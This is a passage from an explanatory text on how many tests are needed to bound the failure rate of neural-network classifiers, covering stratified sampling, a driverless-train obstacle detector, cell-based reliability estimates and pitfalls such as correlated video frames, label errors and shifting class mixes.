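The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the exact limit is 0.99 per cent, and 3/*n* gives 1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence means that a network with a failure rate above the limit would fail at least once in at least 95 per cent of runs of the same length.

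To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 tests without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 = 29,955.8). If one test fails, the tester needs about 47,400 tests in total, with no second failure, to reach the same limit. A network that errs only once in 100,000 images, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 29,956 tests.

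Suppose a safety requirement sets this limit separately for 20 classes, such as children at night or cyclists in rain. The tester then needs 20 × 29,956 = 599,120 tests without a failure, whereas 20 would be enough if the members of each class all behaved alike. The network that errs once in 100,000 images would pass them all only about one time in 400. Even if it did, each of the 20 statements would hold only at 95 per cent confidence, and one or more may be wrong. The Bonferroni correction gives 95 per cent confidence that all 20 hold, but it doubles the number of tests to about 1.2 million.

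If the requirement concerns only the overall failure rate, 29,956 random images from the operational distribution are enough, however the tester divides them. But a class that makes up one image in 1,000 would get about 30 of them, enough to show only that the class's failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

### Adding up the classes

If class *i* receives a share *p*ᵢ of the inputs in use and has failure rate θᵢ, the overall rate is

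$$\theta=\sum_i p_i\,\theta_i$$

The stratified estimate replaces each θᵢ with the share of failures among the *n*ᵢ tests from that class. If the tests are independent, the estimate has variance Σ *p*ᵢ²θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)/*n*ᵢ. Whether this beats drawing all the images at random depends on how much the classes differ. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, explain the gain with the law of total variance, which here takes the form

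$$\theta(1-\theta)=\sum_i p_i\,\theta_i(1-\theta_i)+\sum_i p_i(\theta_i-\theta)^2$$

The left side is the variance of one random test. If the tester divides tests among the classes in proportion to their shares of inputs, only the first term on the right remains. The second term is the reduction in variance, which is zero if every class has the same failure rate.

The next table compares three networks, each with an overall failure rate of 2 per cent. It shows how many labelled images each method needs to match the precision of 1,000 randomly chosen ones.

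| Failure rates in the two classes | In proportion to share | Same number per class | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in both (90% and 10% of images) | 1,000 | 1,640 | 1,000 |
| 1% in the common class, 11% in the rare one (90% and 10%) | 954 | 918 | 745 |
| 0.2% in the common class, 90% in the rare one (98% and 2%) | 194 | 203 | 129 |

In the second row, the rare class is eleven times worse than the common one, yet proportional sampling saves less than 5 per cent. The savings in the third row are large because the classes are almost homogeneous. Hamlet and Taylor found a similar pattern for detecting failures.

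Stratifying doesn't reduce the number of clean tests needed below 29,956 either, because it doesn't help if all classes fail equally often, and the tester can't rule that out in advance.

The best allocation gives more tests to classes that are large or have uncertain results, so the tester first needs rough estimates of the failure rates. One source is the network's own confidence. In the second row, the tester could put 26 per cent of the tests into a low-confidence group that holds 10 per cent of the images. Li and colleagues found that this works very well when the network suits the data and badly when it doesn't. If both groups fail 5 per cent of the time, that allocation needs 13 per cent more labels than random sampling. An unsuitable network also tends to be confident when it is wrong, and the tester is running the test to find out whether the network suits its new surroundings.

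They describe a hospital that wants to check a foreign provider's network on its own scans. It can collect images easily, but it may need a biopsy to label one. Their preferred method picks a small set of images whose outputs in the network's last hidden layer are distributed like those of the whole unlabelled collection, and the hospital labels only these. They report that it needs about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. The method estimates accuracy on the collected scans, so it can't correct for scans the hospital didn't collect.

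### Driverless freight trains

A driverless freight train needs a system that detects obstacles on the track. The system's most dangerous error is to report a clear track when an obstacle is there. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) take 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours, as the tolerable rate for this error and propose a design for trains running at up to 120 km/h. Each of its three modules has two channels, one using a neural network and the other a conventional image-processing program. The train brakes if the modules disagree, so an obstacle goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

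They assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, that the channels err independently, and that an obstacle or a degraded picture occurs twice a day. The rate of unnoticed misses is then

$$\frac{2}{24}\times 0.04^{6}\approx 3.4\times 10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}$$

which is almost 300 times better than required. One module alone would reach only 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.)

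The companion report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), sets out how to test the 4 per cent. Its authors calculate that plain random testing needs 367,702 images to estimate such a rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence. They call the independence of these images the crucial problem, because pictures that look different to people may not be different to the network. They therefore propose a partition based on the network itself.

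Two images belong to the same class if a chain of straight lines through pixel space connects them without the network's answer changing along the way. The network must also classify all the images on the chain correctly or all of them incorrectly. Every class is homogeneous by definition, like the perfect classes of Hamlet and Taylor. It is also just as hard to identify, because the images along a line between two photographs are unlabeled blends.

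The estimated probability of a dangerous error is the combined probability of all known classes in which the network misses an obstacle, plus the probability of a class that no test has reached:

$$p_{\text{error}}\approx\sum_{c\ \text{missed}}p_c+p_{\text{new}}$$

Peleska and colleagues cautiously assume that the network misses the obstacle in every unknown class.

They tried the partition on handwritten digits, with 0, 1 and 2 standing for obstacles and all other digits for a clear track. The network was tiny, with one filter and one hidden layer of 128 units. Among 60,000 training images, they found only five classes of correctly classified images. A test set of a few dozen digits would probably reach all five, so we would learn little about the network by covering them. The network missed six obstacles in the training data, or 0.01 per cent of all training images (the report gives 0.1).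 On the 10,000 test images it missed 52 obstacles, or roughly 1.7 per cent of the 3,000 or so images that show one.

The numbers for trains are invented because no public set of railway obstacles existed when they wrote. They assume ten types of obstacle, at most two at a time, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, making 330 classes of errors, and each class receives about 0.012 per cent of the images. A random sample needs 52,617 images on average to include every class, so they use batches of 90,000 to be safe. Five batches, or 450,000 images, give an estimated miss rate of 2.0 per cent, with an upper limit of about 2.1 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence.

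Treating the same 450,000 images as one random sample gives a slightly smaller limit, 2.06 per cent, without using classes. The batches in the example also happen to agree unusually well, and with the expected variation between them the limit would be 2.15 per cent. The partition does give the tester a way to look for unknown classes. Simulations suggested that a class missed by all the batches would have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵. But the simple formula gives nearly the same limit, 3/450,000, or 0.7 × 10⁻⁵, at 95 per cent confidence.

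The gain in precision also applies to each channel's miss rate, which matters far less to the calculation than whether the channels fail independently. With six independent channels, each could miss 10 per cent of obstacles and the train would still meet its target, and a few hundred images could show that a channel does no worse than that. But if one obstacle in 10,000 were invisible to all six channels, say a dark tarpaulin at night, the rate of unnoticed misses would be about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, over 80 times the tolerable rate. The design can tolerate only 1.2 such obstacles in a million. To show this directly, a tester would need about 2.5 million different obstacles, with none missed by all six channels.

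Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking independence by finding the pixels each channel relied on and applying a statistical test to the two sets. This test doesn't measure the probability that both channels miss the same object, because channels that look at different pixels can still both miss a dark object. For fog and snow, Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that its pictures are unusable.

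Computing the classes took up to 3.4 hours for 41,377 small greyscale images. Peleska and colleagues expected colour photographs to be manageable and planned to try railway images next, but no such trial seems to have appeared by 2026.

### Cells weighted by how often they occur

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, join the two kinds of evidence differently. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how robust the classifier is in each one, and weight the results by the operational profile, their term for the operational distribution. If *f*ᵢ is the share of cell *i* on which the classifier is wrong, the probability of misclassification per input is in essence

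$$\text{pmi}=\sum_i p_i f_i$$

Suppose three cells receive 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the inputs, and the classifier is wrong on 0, 0.1 and 2 per cent of the inputs in each, respectively. The overall error rate is 0.23 per cent, of which 0.20 comes from the rarest cell. A proof can replace sampling in a cell. If a certified radius covers the whole cell and the classifier's answer is right, the cell adds nothing to the error rate.

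The method works without knowledge of the classifier's internals and gives confidence levels for its results. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated a prototype on what they call simplified case studies, so their results don't show whether it would work for a camera network in a car.

The main difficulty is choosing the size of the cells, which have to be small enough that all the images in a cell have the same correct label, but large enough that the tester can estimate how often each cell occurs. For photographs, these requirements conflict. A standard estimate of the chance that the next image falls into a new cell is the share of recorded images that are alone in their cell. If a developer records 10,000 road images and each lands in its own cell, that estimate is 100 per cent, and the tester has to guess how often unseen cells occur from the images nearby. Dividing a generative model's latent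 space into cells instead reduces the number of dimensions, but the tester's estimate then leaves out images that the model can't represent.

The images in a cell may also be unevenly spread. Early work on small neighbourhoods showed that adding random pixel noise to a photograph almost never produces an adversarial example. Noise also doesn't produce a slightly different pose or a lower sun. The failure rate measured with noise can therefore be far from the rate among real images in the same cell.

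### Samples, labels and versions

All these formulas assume independent random tests. At 30 frames per second, 29,956 frames are less than 17 minutes of video. If that video has 100 scenes and the network passes or fails each scene as a whole, the tester has only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises from 0.01 per cent to about 3 per cent. Runs of an evolutionary search aren't independent either, so they can't count towards *n*.

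Wrong labels cause two kinds of error. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, about 30 of the 29,956 tests will wrongly appear to fail, and a person can check these again. The opposite error is harder to notice, because a labeller may overlook the same dimly lit pedestrian as the network, and the test then counts as passed. If labellers catch only half of the network's failures, the tester needs twice as many tests with no observed failures to establish the same limit on the failure rate.

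The network must also stay the same. After retraining, earlier passes apply only to the old version, and rerunning the images that exposed a failure doesn't provide a clean random sample. Testing many versions until one passes also weakens the result. A network with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 images has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 29,956 tests. If a developer submits 14 such versions, each tested on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is 51 per cent.

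### A different mix of classes

The overall rate can change because the *p*ᵢ change, even if the network stays the same and every θᵢ is known exactly. Suppose the network misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 11 per cent at night.

| | Share at night | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 10% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2% |
| Winter | 40% | 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% = 5% |

If winter nights are like summer nights, a tester who kept separate results for day and night can calculate the winter figure without new tests. The overall 2 per cent alone isn't enough for this, so strata are worth keeping even when they don't reduce the number of labels needed.

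The same applies to a limit from clean tests. If all 29,956 tests followed the summer mix, the overall summer rate was below 1 in 10,000. All the failures could lie in the night class, whose share grows fourfold, so the winter rate could be up to 4 in 10,000. In general, the limit grows by at most the largest factor by which any class's share increases. If a class was absent from the tests, such as snow in a summer sample, that factor is infinite and the tests give no limit.
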